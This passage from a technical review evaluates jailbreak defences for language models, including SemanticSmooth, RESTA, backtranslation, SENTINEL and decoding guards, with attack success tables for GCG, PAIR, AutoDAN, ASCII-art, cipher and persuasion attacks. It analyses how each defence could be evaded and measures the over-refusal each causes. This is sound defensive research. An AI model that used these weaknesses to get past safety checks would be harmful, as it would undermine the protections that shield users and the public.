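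| SemanticSmooth, policy | 28% | 4% | 16% | 22% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, policy | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% |
| Erase-and-check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

Disrupt-and-rectify did slightly better than SemanticSmooth on every model, and PAIR's attack success rates against it were at most four points higher than those of replayed prompts. This is encouraging, but PAIR is a fairly weak adaptive attack here because it doesn't search specifically for prompts that still work after being disrupted and rectified.

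The "guarantee" in the title is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the model refuses a single repaired copy with probability α, and shows that N copies give protection of at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For 95% protection with ten copies, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact binomial calculation requires an α of only about 0.70. More importantly, the bound has the same limit as SmoothLLM's certificate, since someone has to measure α for each attack. The paper then calculates how much damage is enough as if a Lipschitz constant guaranteed a minimum rate of change, when it only sets a maximum.

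### Adding noise inside the model

RESTA, the defence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings instead of changing its text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds different noise to each. The model then predicts the first token of the reply from each copy, and RESTA keeps the most common prediction. It adds that token to all ten copies and repeats the process for the next one.

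The voting stops after 20 tokens, and the model then finishes the reply from the original prompt and the opening it has already written. The reasoning is that a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The defence needs no judge or second model, but the defender has to run the model and have access to its internals.

The researchers tried several kinds of noise. One of them changes only the length of an embedding e and leaves its direction alone:

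e′ = e + z × e/‖e‖

where z is a random number with standard deviation σ. This version assumes that an embedding's direction carries the meaning of the token, so the noise can disturb an attack without making ordinary text unreadable. At a σ of 1.0, it compares with SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B as follows. IFEval is another name for the InstructionFollow test.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
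|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 66% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA did better on all four measures, although it still lost much of the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Less noise preserved more of that ability. At a σ of 0.4, the IFEval score was 44.4% and PAIR succeeded half the time. The paper picks different settings for different attacks, which a company couldn't do, but RESTA still did better in the comparison that used 1.0 throughout. With character damage instead of embedding noise, the same token-by-token vote let 44% of GCG attacks succeed, so the embedding noise seems to matter more than the new way of voting.

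All of these tests replayed ready-made prompts, so none used an attack adapted to RESTA. RESTA could be easier to attack with gradients than SmoothLLM because embedding noise doesn't change the number of tokens. An attacker with the model's parameters could therefore average gradients over many noisy copies. Another possible weakness is that RESTA switches back to the original prompt after 20 tokens, so if a jailbreak delayed the harmful part of the reply past that point, the model would generate it without noise.

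## Backtranslation: inferring the request from the model's answer

Backtranslation has a language model guess the request from the target model's answer, without using the attacker's text. Paraphrasing and smoothing modify that text instead, and a persuasive scenario often survives the changes.

### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues write S for the user's prompt, M for the target model and B for the model that makes the guess. B can be the same model as M. The algorithm has six steps:

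1. The target model answers the prompt, giving O = M(S).
2. If O is a refusal, the user gets a stock refusal and the process ends.
3. Otherwise B reads O and guesses a request, S′ = B(O).
4. If S′ fits O too poorly, the user gets O and the process ends.
5. Otherwise the target model answers the guess, giving O′ = M(S′).
6. If O′ is a refusal, the user gets the stock refusal. If not, the user gets O.

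B is instructed to infer the request behind the answer and, if several are possible, to give the most harmful one. B doesn't receive the original prompt. The user never sees S′ or O′, so a harmless prompt that passes the check gets the same answer as it would without the defence. The refusal message is always the same, so an attacker can't tell whether the model refused the original prompt or the inferred one.

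The program treats a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 28 phrases. Most are apologies or statements such as "I cannot", but the list also includes "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!". A helpful answer about which fireworks are illegal in Texas would count as a refusal at step 2, and the user would never see it.

The broad list can also stop harmful answers. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a disclaimer. If the disclaimer contains a listed word, step 2 blocks the answer before B guesses the request. Wang and colleagues didn't test the phrase list on its own, so it's unclear how much of backtranslation's success comes from it.

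### What the attacker can still influence

In the role-play example where GPT-3.5-turbo answered the paraphrased prompt, B inferred a five-word instruction from the model's answer, to steal from a high-value target, and GPT-3.5-turbo refused it. In another example, the attacker's prompt contained several hundred words of role-play, but the answer included almost none of it, so B guessed a one-line request for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour.

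To get past this defence, an attacker needs a prompt whose answer contains the harmful material but leads B to infer a harmless request. These aims conflict because the details that make an answer useful to the attacker also tend to reveal its purpose.

The prompt still has some influence over the guess, because it shapes the answer. Wang and colleagues show a GCG attack on Vicuna-13B in which the clean request was about stealing from a charity and the suffix happened to contain the word "website". Vicuna's answer was about stealing from the charity's website, and B's guess mentioned the website too. The guess was still blunt enough for Vicuna to refuse, but an attacker could try to influence the guess this way on purpose.

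The defence also needs the target model to refuse the guess. For attacks that get a harmful answer from the undefended model, the share that backtranslation stops is roughly

P(guess reveals the harm) × P(filter lets the check run) × P(target refuses the guess)

where each probability assumes that the steps before it succeeded. With no defence, 46 of 50 PAIR attacks succeeded on Vicuna-13B. With backtranslation, three did. It therefore stopped about 93% of the attacks that would have worked, so each of the three steps must have succeeded at least 93% of the time, unless the phrase list blocked some of them first.

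If a target model refused only 70% of the inferred requests, the defence would stop only 70% of attacks, even if every inference were correct. A model with no safety training would refuse almost none of the inferred requests.

Wang and colleagues see this dependence as a strength as well as a limit. Safety training has already taught the target model to refuse harmful requests, so it needs no training for a new task such as classifying text. They compared backtranslation with a "response check", in which the target model rates the harmfulness of its own answer from 1 to 10. Llama 2 and Vicuna were much less reliable at this than at refusing, and rated most harmless exchanges as unethical or illegal.

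### Skipping guesses that don't fit

B sometimes guesses badly, and the target model might then refuse a request that the user never made. Suppose someone asks for the best way to steal a car in a video game, and B's guess leaves out the game. The target model refuses to help steal a car, so the user loses a good answer.

The filter at step 4 tries to catch such mistakes by measuring how likely the target model would be to write O in reply to S′:

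l = (1/n) × [log P(O₁ | S′) + log P(O₂ | S′, O₁) + … + log P(Oₙ | S′, O₁ … Oₙ₋₁)]

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the first n tokens of the answer, and P is the probability the target model assigns to each. Wang and colleagues set n to 150. If l is below a threshold γ, the program treats the guess as a mismatch and returns the original answer. An answer full of details from a video game is an unlikely reply to a question about real cars, so l would be low and the user would still get the answer.

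This is the same calculation as in the perplexity filter, with the sign reversed and the answer in place of the prompt. At the chosen threshold of −2.0, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities must be at least 13.5%.

A safety-trained model is likely to refuse a harmful S′, so it gives the opening of a compliant answer a very low probability even when the guess is right. This could make the test reject a correct guess, but averaging the log-probability over 150 tokens mostly solves the problem. If the first token has a probability of one in a thousand, it lowers the average by only about 0.05. With an average over five tokens, it would lower the average by 1.4, and the filter might skip many of the checks that matter.

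Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds on Vicuna-13B. They measured safety against replayed PAIR prompts and quality with GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 10, of answers to 80 harmless prompts:

| Setting | DSR | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| Backtranslation, no filter | 94% | 6.11 |
| Backtranslation, γ = −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
| Backtranslation, γ = −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

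The filter at −2.0 recovered a third of the lost quality without letting any additional attacks through. At −1.0 it raised quality by only another 0.06 and let through two more attacks out of 50, so −2.0 looks like the better choice.

It still leaves a loss of 0.46. If a stock refusal scores 1, wrongly refusing about six of the 80 harmless prompts would produce that loss. Wang and colleagues say that a threshold of −2.0 already removes most of the unreasonable guesses. The remaining refusals therefore probably come from reasonable guesses that Vicuna refused anyway or from harmless answers that happened to contain a listed phrase.

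The filter needs the target model's token probabilities, so it was used only on open models. On GPT-3.5-turbo, quality fell by only 0.11 without the filter, even though Vicuna-13B inferred the requests in both cases. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend on the target model as well as on the model that infers the request.

### The 2024 results

The original tests used models from 2023 that developers have since replaced. Each attack on Vicuna-13B covered 50 requests from AdvBench, so one request changes the defence success rate (DSR) by two percentage points. These are the DSRs against attacks that were not designed to get around the defence. AutoDAN here refers to the genetic algorithm that refines hand-written jailbreaks.

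| Attack and target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Response check | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna-13B | 8% | 92% | 84% | 30% | 98% |
| PAIR, Vicuna-13B | 8% | 76% | 80% | 32% | 94% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-13B | 4% | 24% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5-turbo | 36% | 70% | 78% | 66% | 88% |
| Persuasive prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8% | 20% | 38% | 30% | 70% |

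The six-point difference between backtranslation and SmoothLLM on GCG amounts to three requests, which could easily be chance. On AutoDAN, backtranslation beats the next best defence by 33 requests. AutoDAN wraps the request in a long role-play that stays readable when a few letters are changed and keeps its meaning when reworded. Backtranslation and the response check both avoid the role-play because they use only the answer, but the response check relied on Vicuna's poor judgement of harm.

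SmoothLLM ran in a weak setting, with only three copies and 10% swaps. More copies would probably have helped it against GCG. They wouldn't have helped against AutoDAN, because most of the votes went to the attack and adding copies makes the majority result more likely.

On Llama-2-13B, SmoothLLM and backtranslation scored within two points of each other on all three attacks. The large advantages appear on models that are easier to jailbreak.

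Backtranslation also stopped more than 90% of the attacks on Vicuna-13B that used each of ten fixed, hand-written jailbreak templates. With one of those templates, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing did worse than no defence.

Backtranslation got its lowest score in the table on the persuasive prompts, where it stopped about two thirds of those that had worked on the undefended model. Some of the rest may have produced only mild answers, because the judge in this test counted anything above the lowest harmfulness rating as a jailbreak, and backtranslation is likely to infer a mild request from a mild answer. When Wang and colleagues tried an even simpler defence, putting one example of a refusal in front of the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's DSR on these prompts rose to 90%. But that defence was far less consistent than backtranslation, reaching only 22% against AutoDAN on Vicuna-13B.

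They also varied the model that makes the guess, keeping Vicuna-13B as the target:

| Model used as B | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% | 92% | 92% | 6.42 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 98% | 94% | 96% | 6.16 |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 92% | 6.34 |

The choice made little difference. What appears to be the same test, AutoDAN with Vicuna as B, gave a score of 92% here and 96% in the main results, so differences of a few points mean very little.

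Wang and colleagues conclude that a relatively small model can guess the request. This is plausible because summing up an answer in one line is easy, but the open models they tried as B were the same size as the target. When the target model wrote only the first 20 tokens of the second answer, O′, which is enough to show most refusals, the DSR against GCG fell only from 98% to 96%, a difference of one request.

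### How a harmful answer can still reach the user

The algorithm returns the original answer at steps 4 and 6, and a harmful answer can reach those steps in three ways. This analysis is based on the algorithm's design, because Wang and colleagues don't count how often each failure happened.

B may guess a harmless request even when the answer is harmful. If the answer presents harmful details as part of a story, B could guess that the user asked for a story, a request the target model would not refuse. The instruction to prefer the most harmful request helps, but B still has to recognise that the details would work outside the story. B is also a language model reading text that the attacker has influenced, so it could be open to the same kind of manipulation as a paraphraser.

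Alternatively, B may guess correctly and the target model may accept the guess. This will happen often with a model that has weak safety training. It will sometimes happen with a better-trained one, particularly if the guess is vaguer than the real request, because a vague request can seem more innocent. In the role-play example, the guess no longer mentioned a charity, but GPT-3.5-turbo still refused it.

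The phrase list can also let a harmful output through when the target model does refuse. If the matching is exact, a short refusal written with curly apostrophes, like the refusals that Niloy and Rahaman's rule missed, could contain none of Wang and colleagues' 28 phrases. The program would then count O′ as an answer and give the user the harmful O.

The filter can also skip the check even when B has guessed correctly. It measures how likely O is as a reply to the guessed request, but a jailbreak often asks for an unusual voice or format that the guess may leave out. The target model would then assign O a low probability, and l could fall below −2.0. The ablation suggests that this was rare for PAIR on Vicuna, because the DSR was 94% with and without the filter. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for attacks that produce stranger outputs.

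All three failures lead to the answer being released, because backtranslation releases it whenever it finds no reason to refuse. This protects ordinary users from B's mistakes, but it also means an attacker only has to confuse one step. A company could reverse step 4 and refuse whenever the guess doesn't fit, but it would then block every harmless answer that B misreads.

Backtranslation could fail on ciphers, which Wang and colleagues warn B may not be able to handle. If the target model answers in code and B can't read it, B will probably guess the wrong request. The filter may then skip the check, or the target model may accept the mistaken guess, and in both cases the encoded answer goes to the user. Wang and colleagues also did not test white-box attacks on the whole system, and PAIR did considerably better when it ran against the defended system.

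### Later tests on newer models

Zhao and colleagues tested backtranslation against seven attacks, each applied to all 520 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The average DSR rose from 31.0% to 85.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 75.1% on Mistral-7B. SmoothLLM reached only 44.2% and 26.2%. This is good evidence that the 2024 results extend beyond a few old models, although the protection was less complete than in 2024.

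Backtranslation did worst on an attack that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, with a DSR of 66.9% on Qwen and 59.4% on Mistral. It isn't obvious which step failed, because if the model reconstructs the request and answers it in plain English, B should have ample information to infer the request.

Backtranslation raised Mistral's DSR on plain AdvBench requests from 44.4% to 91.3%. This is also surprising, because the defence relies on the model's own refusals and should have helped little when the undefended model gave unsafe answers to more than half of these requests.

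One possible explanation is that B's guesses are blunter than the original requests, because B has to pick the most harmful reading. Another is that Mistral answered many requests but added warnings that the phrase list misclassified as refusals. If so, much of the gain came from matching a few words rather than from inferring a request. On XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, backtranslation also caused more wrong refusals on Mistral (57) than on Qwen (37).

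Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence in which the model judges whether its own answer is harmful. Its average DSR was slightly below backtranslation's on Qwen, at 80.1%, but far above it on Mistral, at 93.6%. In these tests, models were no longer clearly more reliable at refusing harmful requests than at judging their own answers.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, found a bigger reversal when they used backtranslation to detect harmful content. They tested eight open models on five datasets and scored each method by its F1:

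F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that the method flags. Backtranslation's average F1 ranged from 45.7 on Qwen2.5-72B to 78.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the same models whether the prompt was harmful scored higher on every model, between 82.9 and 86.7.

This test is somewhat unfair to backtranslation as a jailbreak defence, because the datasets label the prompt while backtranslation works from the answer. If a model replies to a harmful prompt with safe advice, B will infer a harmless request and the program will let the advice through. That counts as a miss, although the user has seen nothing harmful. This might help to explain why a large model such as Qwen2.5-72B did so badly. Even so, part of the case for using refusals instead of direct judgement was that the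 models of 2023 were bad at judging, and newer models are much better at it.

### Other ways to infer intent

Several later defences also try to uncover the real request, but by different methods. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), one model reads the target model's answer and proposes three possible original prompts instead of one. If each guess had an independent 70% chance of revealing the harm, at least one would do so 97% of the time. The actual gain would be smaller, because guesses by the same model about the same answer will share many mistakes.

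*SAID* (2025) describes a defence in which the target model extracts the main aims of the user's prompt. The defence tests each aim with a short safety prefix attached and rejects the whole prompt if any of them leads to a refusal. It doesn't need to generate a full answer first, but it has to read the attacker's text, which backtranslation was meant to avoid. Rejecting the prompt after a single refusal also makes the defence less likely to miss an attack but more likely to refuse a prompt wrongly.

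*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains the target model to write a short analysis of a prompt's intent before it answers. GPT-4.1 writes the example analyses for training, which cover both harmful and harmless prompts. This method needs no second model after training, but unlike the defences covered here, it changes the target model.

Zhao and colleagues' own defence, SafeProbing, checks the answer without inferring the request. At random points while the target model is writing, SafeProbing measures the probability that a fine-tuned copy of the model would continue the text by saying that the text is illegal and unethical. If the probability is high enough, SafeProbing stops the answer. Its average DSR was 95.1% on Qwen and 98.2% on Mistral, and it wrongly refused 18 and 11 of the XSTest questions, respectively.

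A rival defence beat backtranslation on Qwen across the three attacks even without fine-tuning, with a defence success rate (DSR) of 90.3% against 77.1% and fewer wrong refusals. Its developers ran this test, so it needs an independent repeat. But the result suggests that a defence can detect a harmful answer from the answer itself, without inferring the request.

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called SENTINEL, which uses both the prompt and the answer. It assumes that the parts of a prompt that express the real request will resemble the answer, and that the surrounding disguise won't. For example, if someone buried a question about shade-tolerant vegetables in a long pirate story, the answer would resemble the question much more than the story around it.

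SENTINEL divides both texts into short overlapping windows and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. It then chooses weights p for the prompt's windows and q for the answer's windows that minimise

pᵀD₁₂q − α(pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q)

D₁₂ holds the distances in meaning between prompt windows and answer windows, while D₁₁ and D₂₂ hold the distances within each text. The first term favours windows that match across the two texts. The second prevents all the weight from going to a single phrase, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

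The program keeps the tokens with the most weight and scores them by how far they push the target model's internal state in a direction associated with refusal. It repeats this as the model writes and stops the answer if the score is too high. The defender therefore needs access to the model's internals, whereas backtranslation without its filter needs only the model's replies.

In tests with 300 cases per attack, SENTINEL reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 67.3% to 7.3% and GCG's from 81.7% to 6.0%. Chen and colleagues describe its over-refusal as low, which is fair for ordinary questions, where it wrongly refused 1.6% to 3.1%. But on borderline harmless questions, the rate on Vicuna rose from 5.3% to 20.8%. Chen and colleagues didn't compare SENTINEL with backtranslation.

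They also tested an attacker who had full access to the target model and tried to make SENTINEL ignore the harmful part of the prompt. When the attacker optimised only for a compliant opening, SENTINEL's weights failed to identify the harmful words, but the answers often drifted off topic or became gibberish. When the attacker also optimised for a harmful answer, the weights identified the harmful words almost perfectly. The attack success rate stayed below 7% in both cases.

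This supports the idea that an answer can't easily be both useful to an attacker and misleading about its purpose. However, the results table doesn't include the same attacks with SENTINEL switched off, so some may have failed because they were weak.

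## Results against encoded, disguised and persuasive prompts

Most of the results so far are for GCG suffixes and PAIR's rewritten prompts. But an attacker can hide a request in odd spelling, a cipher, ASCII art, or a language rare in safety training. These prompts usually have no fragile suffix to break, so a defence's score against GCG is a poor guide to how it handles them.

### Five places to hide a request

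The effect of a defence depends on where the disguise lies. This is what each defence should do, judging from how it works:

| Disguise | Paraphrasing | Character damage | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and spelling, such as broken words or look-alike letters | Probably corrects the spelling and exposes the request | Adds more errors of the same kind | Works if the answer is in normal English |
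| Encodings and ciphers, such as Base64, formal logic or code | May decode the text, copy it, garble it or refuse it | Corrupts the hidden message | Works if the answer is in plain language, but not if it is encoded too |
| Visual layout, such as a word drawn with characters | Tends to lose the drawing | Swaps leave the shape visible, while insertions push lines out of place | Works if the answer makes the hidden word clear |
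| Uncommon languages | Helps if the paraphrase is in English | Makes a language the model knows poorly even harder to read | Works if the guessing model can read the answer |
| Fluent framing, such as role play or persuasion | Keeps the frame | Leaves the frame readable | Often loses the frame, because little of it reaches the answer |

SmoothLLM's effect on encoded prompts depends heavily on how it alters characters. Base64 turns every three letters into four characters, and each letter depends on two of those characters. If SmoothLLM swaps 10% of the characters, a letter stays intact with a probability of about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so up to 19% of the hidden letters change. A capable model might still guess the message. Inserting a character does more damage because it shifts everything after it out of position. The same changes also damage harmless code that a programmer pastes in.

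### Meaning, form and framing

Arguably, no input transformation can deal with every disguise. If it preserves a prompt's meaning, it also preserves any attack that works through meaning, such as a persuasive story. Destroying the meaning stops the attack but also spoils ordinary users' prompts.

The argument works well for persuasion but is too broad for encodings. A request in Base64 means the same thing as its plain English version, which a safety-trained model refuses, so the attack works because of the form of the text. A transformation that put the request into ordinary English without changing its meaning would help the model refuse.

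So a transformation's effect depends on which part of the prompt it changes. A disguised prompt contains a request, often a frame such as a story or a claim of authority, and the form in which the attacker writes both. Paraphrasing changes the form but keeps the request and the frame. Summarising also drops some of the frame, which may be why it stopped more PAIR attacks than SmoothLLM did in tests by Ji and colleagues. Backtranslation can discard both the form and the frame because it infers a new prompt from the model's answer.

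Removing a frame can make a harmless request seem harmful, as in the earlier example of stealing a car in a video game.

For disguises that rely on form, the argument therefore depends on whether a real paraphraser recovers the plain request and whether the target model then refuses it.

### Tests of paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and simpler filters

Three papers that introduce attacks also report how well simple defences stopped them. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied ASCII art, which forms pictures or large letters out of typed characters. They tested 50 harmful requests on each of five models and counted only answers with the highest harm rating. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, studied needlessly obscure wording and judged answers by whether they contained refusal phrases. *NonTextual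 Target Attack* tested fluent rewrites on 100 requests and used a trained classifier to judge the answers.

These are the attack success rates. The prompts appear to be static in every case, so they took no account of the defence.

| Disguise | Target model | Year | No defence | Perplexity filter | Retokenisation | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII art | GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 78% | 78% | 54% | – | 70% |
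| ASCII art | GPT-4 | 2024 | 32% | 28% | 56% | – | 36% |
| ASCII art | Claude 2 | 2024 | 52% | 50% | 30% | – | 8% |
| ASCII art | Gemini Pro | 2024 | 76% | 76% | 86% | – | 52% |
| ASCII art | Llama-2-7B | 2024 | 20% | 18% | 32% | – | 30% |
| Obscure wording | ChatGPT | 2024 | 86% | – | – | – | 53% |
| Obscure wording | GPT-4 | 2024 | 29% | – | – | – | 30% |
| Obscure wording | Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 52% | – | – | – | 15% |
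| Obscure wording | Llama-3-70B | 2024 | 22% | – | – | – | 27% |
| PAIR rewrites | Llama-3-8B | 2025 | 66% | 66% | – | 39% | 38% |
| Rewrites chosen by a trained agent | Llama-3-8B | 2025 | 28% | 28% | – | 22% | 21% |

It is only safe to compare numbers within a row or between rows from the same paper.

The perplexity filter had almost no effect on these attacks. Fluent rewrites have perplexity similar to that of ordinary text, and ASCII art probably gets through because long runs of repeated characters are easy to predict.

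### Losing the hidden word

Paraphrasing cut the average success rate of ASCII-art attacks across the five models from 52% to 39%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it disrupts the layout of the art. The paraphraser, GPT-3.5, probably didn't decode much of it, since the versions they tested could identify no more than 14% of single letters and digits drawn in ASCII art.

Their results on Claude support this. After they added the paraphraser, the share of replies with no refusal phrase rose from 60% to 70%, while the share of extremely harmful answers fell from 52% to 8%. Both changes presumably happened because the paraphraser had removed the hidden word. It would also remove a drawing from a harmless user's prompt.

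However, when the test used only the most effective font, the average share of replies with no refusal phrase fell from 73% to 62% with paraphrasing, so refusals seem to have helped there. The refusal counts are also crude. Elsewhere in the same study, the phrase rule counted only 30% of GPT-3.5's replies to GCG prompts as non-refusals, although 54% of the replies got the highest harm rating.

A model that can read a disguised request may still comply with it. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ASCII art until it recognised about 72% of the test characters, up from 10%. The share of attacks that got the highest harm rating fell only from 72% to 64%, a drop of four requests out of 50.

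Retokenisation improved safety by more than 20 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and Claude but reduced it on GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their attack bypasses retokenisation on every model, which is too strong given the improvements on GPT-3.5 and Claude. They suggest that the spaces added by retokenisation may have helped the attack by acting as a new font.

Those spaces also make this a doubtful test of retokenisation, because the original method splits the same text into different tokens without adding anything. Outside researchers usually can't choose the tokens a commercial model receives, so they have to imitate the method by changing the text. A company that runs its own model could use the original method and might get different results.

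### When the paraphrase is plainer than the prompt

Paraphrasing seems to expose requests hidden by obscure wording. Huang and colleagues say the attack success rate fell mainly because the paraphrases were easier to understand than the original prompts. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the rate on Llama-2-70B fell from 75% to 24%.

If they are right, this is a clear exception to the general argument, because the paraphraser weakens the attack by preserving its meaning.

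However, their prompts also contained instructions meant to discourage refusals, and the paraphraser may have softened those. The paper's analysis of Llama-2-7B's internal state gives some reason to suspect this. Obscure wording alone barely changed how the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but obscure wording with these instructions changed it a lot. Researchers would have to paraphrase the wording and the instructions separately to find the cause.

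The paper also states that paraphrasing lowered the success rate on every model, but its table shows small rises on GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B when ChatGPT was the paraphraser. With GPT-4 as the paraphraser, the rate fell on all seven models, including from 29% to 18% on GPT-4. The choice of paraphraser may therefore matter, though the paper is unclear about the paraphrasers' instructions. One section gives an ordinary paraphrasing instruction, and another gives one that would make the text harder to understand.

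### Role play and persuasion

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM should, by the general argument, do little against fluent framing. On Llama-3-8B, each stopped about two fifths of the PAIR prompts that had worked. This is better than the argument implies, but PAIR's success rate was still nearly 40%. Against the agent's rewrites, each defence stopped about a quarter.

In *NonTextual Target Attack*, paraphrasing also stopped only about two fifths of the GCG attacks that succeeded without it, a far smaller share than in earlier studies. The paraphraser was instructed never to refuse, so the fluent prompts might have succeeded less often against one that could refuse.

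These two defences both did worse than no defence on one of the old role-play templates that Wang and colleagues tried on Vicuna-13B, which was their most awkward result. The templates were fixed in advance, so the attack can't have adapted to either defence.

The study doesn't explain the failure, but SmoothLLM's majority vote could produce it. If the template has a 70% chance of succeeding on each damaged copy, it has a 78% chance of succeeding on at least two of the three copies used in this study, which is enough to win the vote. A paraphraser could make the attack more likely to succeed by stating the role more clearly than the original prompt did. The difference could also be partly due to chance.

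In one example from the same study, GPT-3.5-turbo still adopted the criminal role set by a PAIR prompt and wrote a plan, even though the copy it received had character errors in nearly every phrase. The opening that the prompt asked for was badly garbled, but the reply used it with the correct spelling.

Persuasive prompts fit the general argument best because they work entirely through their meaning, and SmoothLLM and paraphrasing did little against them in the backtranslation study.

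In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 19 attacks on a wider range of models, 49 in all, with and without nine defences of several kinds. Role-play templates remained surprisingly effective on many models, and one succeeded 15% of the time on average. The defences together reduced attack success rates by about a third to a half.

The models mattered at least as much as the defences. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but more than 20% of the time against DeepSeek-R1. Newer models weren't reliably safer, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5. These averages don't separate the defences, so they don't show how much SmoothLLM or paraphrasing contributed.

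One attack in the benchmark makes a small grammatical change to the request and succeeded 13% of the time on average. One of SemanticSmooth's seven transformations makes the same kind of change. The defence could therefore make a model with this weakness answer a request it would otherwise have refused, since a transformation can preserve a prompt's meaning and still move it away from the wording that safety training covered.

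### Asking a model to decode the request

An ordinary paraphraser exposes a hidden request only if it happens to write a plainer version. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that deliberately decodes requests to models that accept text and images. The target model copies out any text in an image, then restates the request in one or two plain sentences without answering it. A separate safety classifier, called a guard, checks the restatement. If the restatement passes, the target model answers the original input.

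One study tested eleven disguises on 100 harmful requests. Five used text: set theory, formal logic, a classical language, Base64 and code. The other six put the request in an image. Adding a decoding step to a guard sharply reduced the success rates of eight or nine of the eleven disguises.

This is better evidence against the general argument than the test of obscure wording, because the step was meant to decode prompts. The guard caught more attacks because the transformation kept the meaning and changed the form. But unlike with paraphrasing, the target model never answers the restated prompt, so these results don't show whether it would have refused.

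The success on classical-language prompts suggests that restating a prompt in plain English could also help against uncommon languages. Direct tests of paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and backtranslation on such prompts seem scarce. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) instead argues for jailbreak detectors that work across languages, which would not depend on a good translation.

Zhang and colleagues also compared decoding with plain rewording. They gave WildGuard, one of their five guards, three versions of the text from the image attacks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the target model, wrote all three:

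| What the guard read | Share of the original request's main words that remained | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transcript | 80% | 92% | 69% |
| Reworded transcript | 25% | 42% | 46% |
| Decoded request | 40% | 69% | 48% |

The harmless requests came from a collection designed to sound dangerous, which explains the high error rates. Still, after rewording, the guard blocked slightly more of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones, because the rewording had removed most of the information that distinguished the two. Decoding restored much of the difference, but the exact transcript remained the best input for catching attacks.

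So paraphrasing doesn't preserve meaning as well as assumed in the general argument, and the loss can help the attacker. How much meaning is lost depends on the model. InternVL3-8B, the other target model in the study, mostly copied the text when told to reword it.

Decoding made the guards worse at blocking harmful requests written as coding tasks. They blocked 97% of the requests in plain text, 43% of the same requests written as coding tasks, and only 18% to 27% after decoding. Zhang and colleagues explain that the harm in these prompts lies in what the code assembles, which a short prose description can leave out.

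Backtranslation has a similar weakness with ciphers, because a model has to infer the request from text that doesn't reveal it.

### Choosing the best disguise for each request

A defence can stop most disguises most of the time and still leave nearly every harmful request open to attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a request as broken if any of the eleven disguises worked:

ASR over the set = (1/|B|) × the sum, over every request b in B, of the largest s(a, b)

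If each of eleven disguises independently worked on 20% of requests, about 91% of requests would have at least one disguise that worked.

Each disguise was static, but this measure gives the attacker the benefit of trying all eleven and keeping the best result. These are the rates for SemanticSmooth and for two of the guards:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 94% |
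| SemanticSmooth | 81% | 83% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 86% |
| WildGuard with decoding | 68% | 70% |
| WildGuard checking the text before and after decoding | 43% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 with decoding | 78% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 checking the text before and after decoding | 49% | 61% |

SemanticSmooth did little to protect either model. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their guard experiments, individual rates varied by up to ten points, so SemanticSmooth's eight-point gain on Qwen may be mostly noise. Increasing the number of rewritten copies from five to ten weakened eight of the eleven disguises and lowered the average attack success rate from 23.5% to 22.0%. But the share of requests that succeeded under at least one disguise rose from 81% to 83%.

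A test like this can also easily overstate how well SemanticSmooth works. One of its steps takes the user's request as input, and the researchers at first mistakenly supplied the request in plain text, which a real defender wouldn't have. The rates above come from the corrected version.

Decoding made Llama Guard 3 worse on Qwen because it was good at recognising harmful code before decoding and bad at it after. Checking the text both before and after decoding fixed much of the problem, since the guard could then block either version. This double check lowered the attack success rate with all five guards on both models, but it also led to more refusals of harmless prompts.

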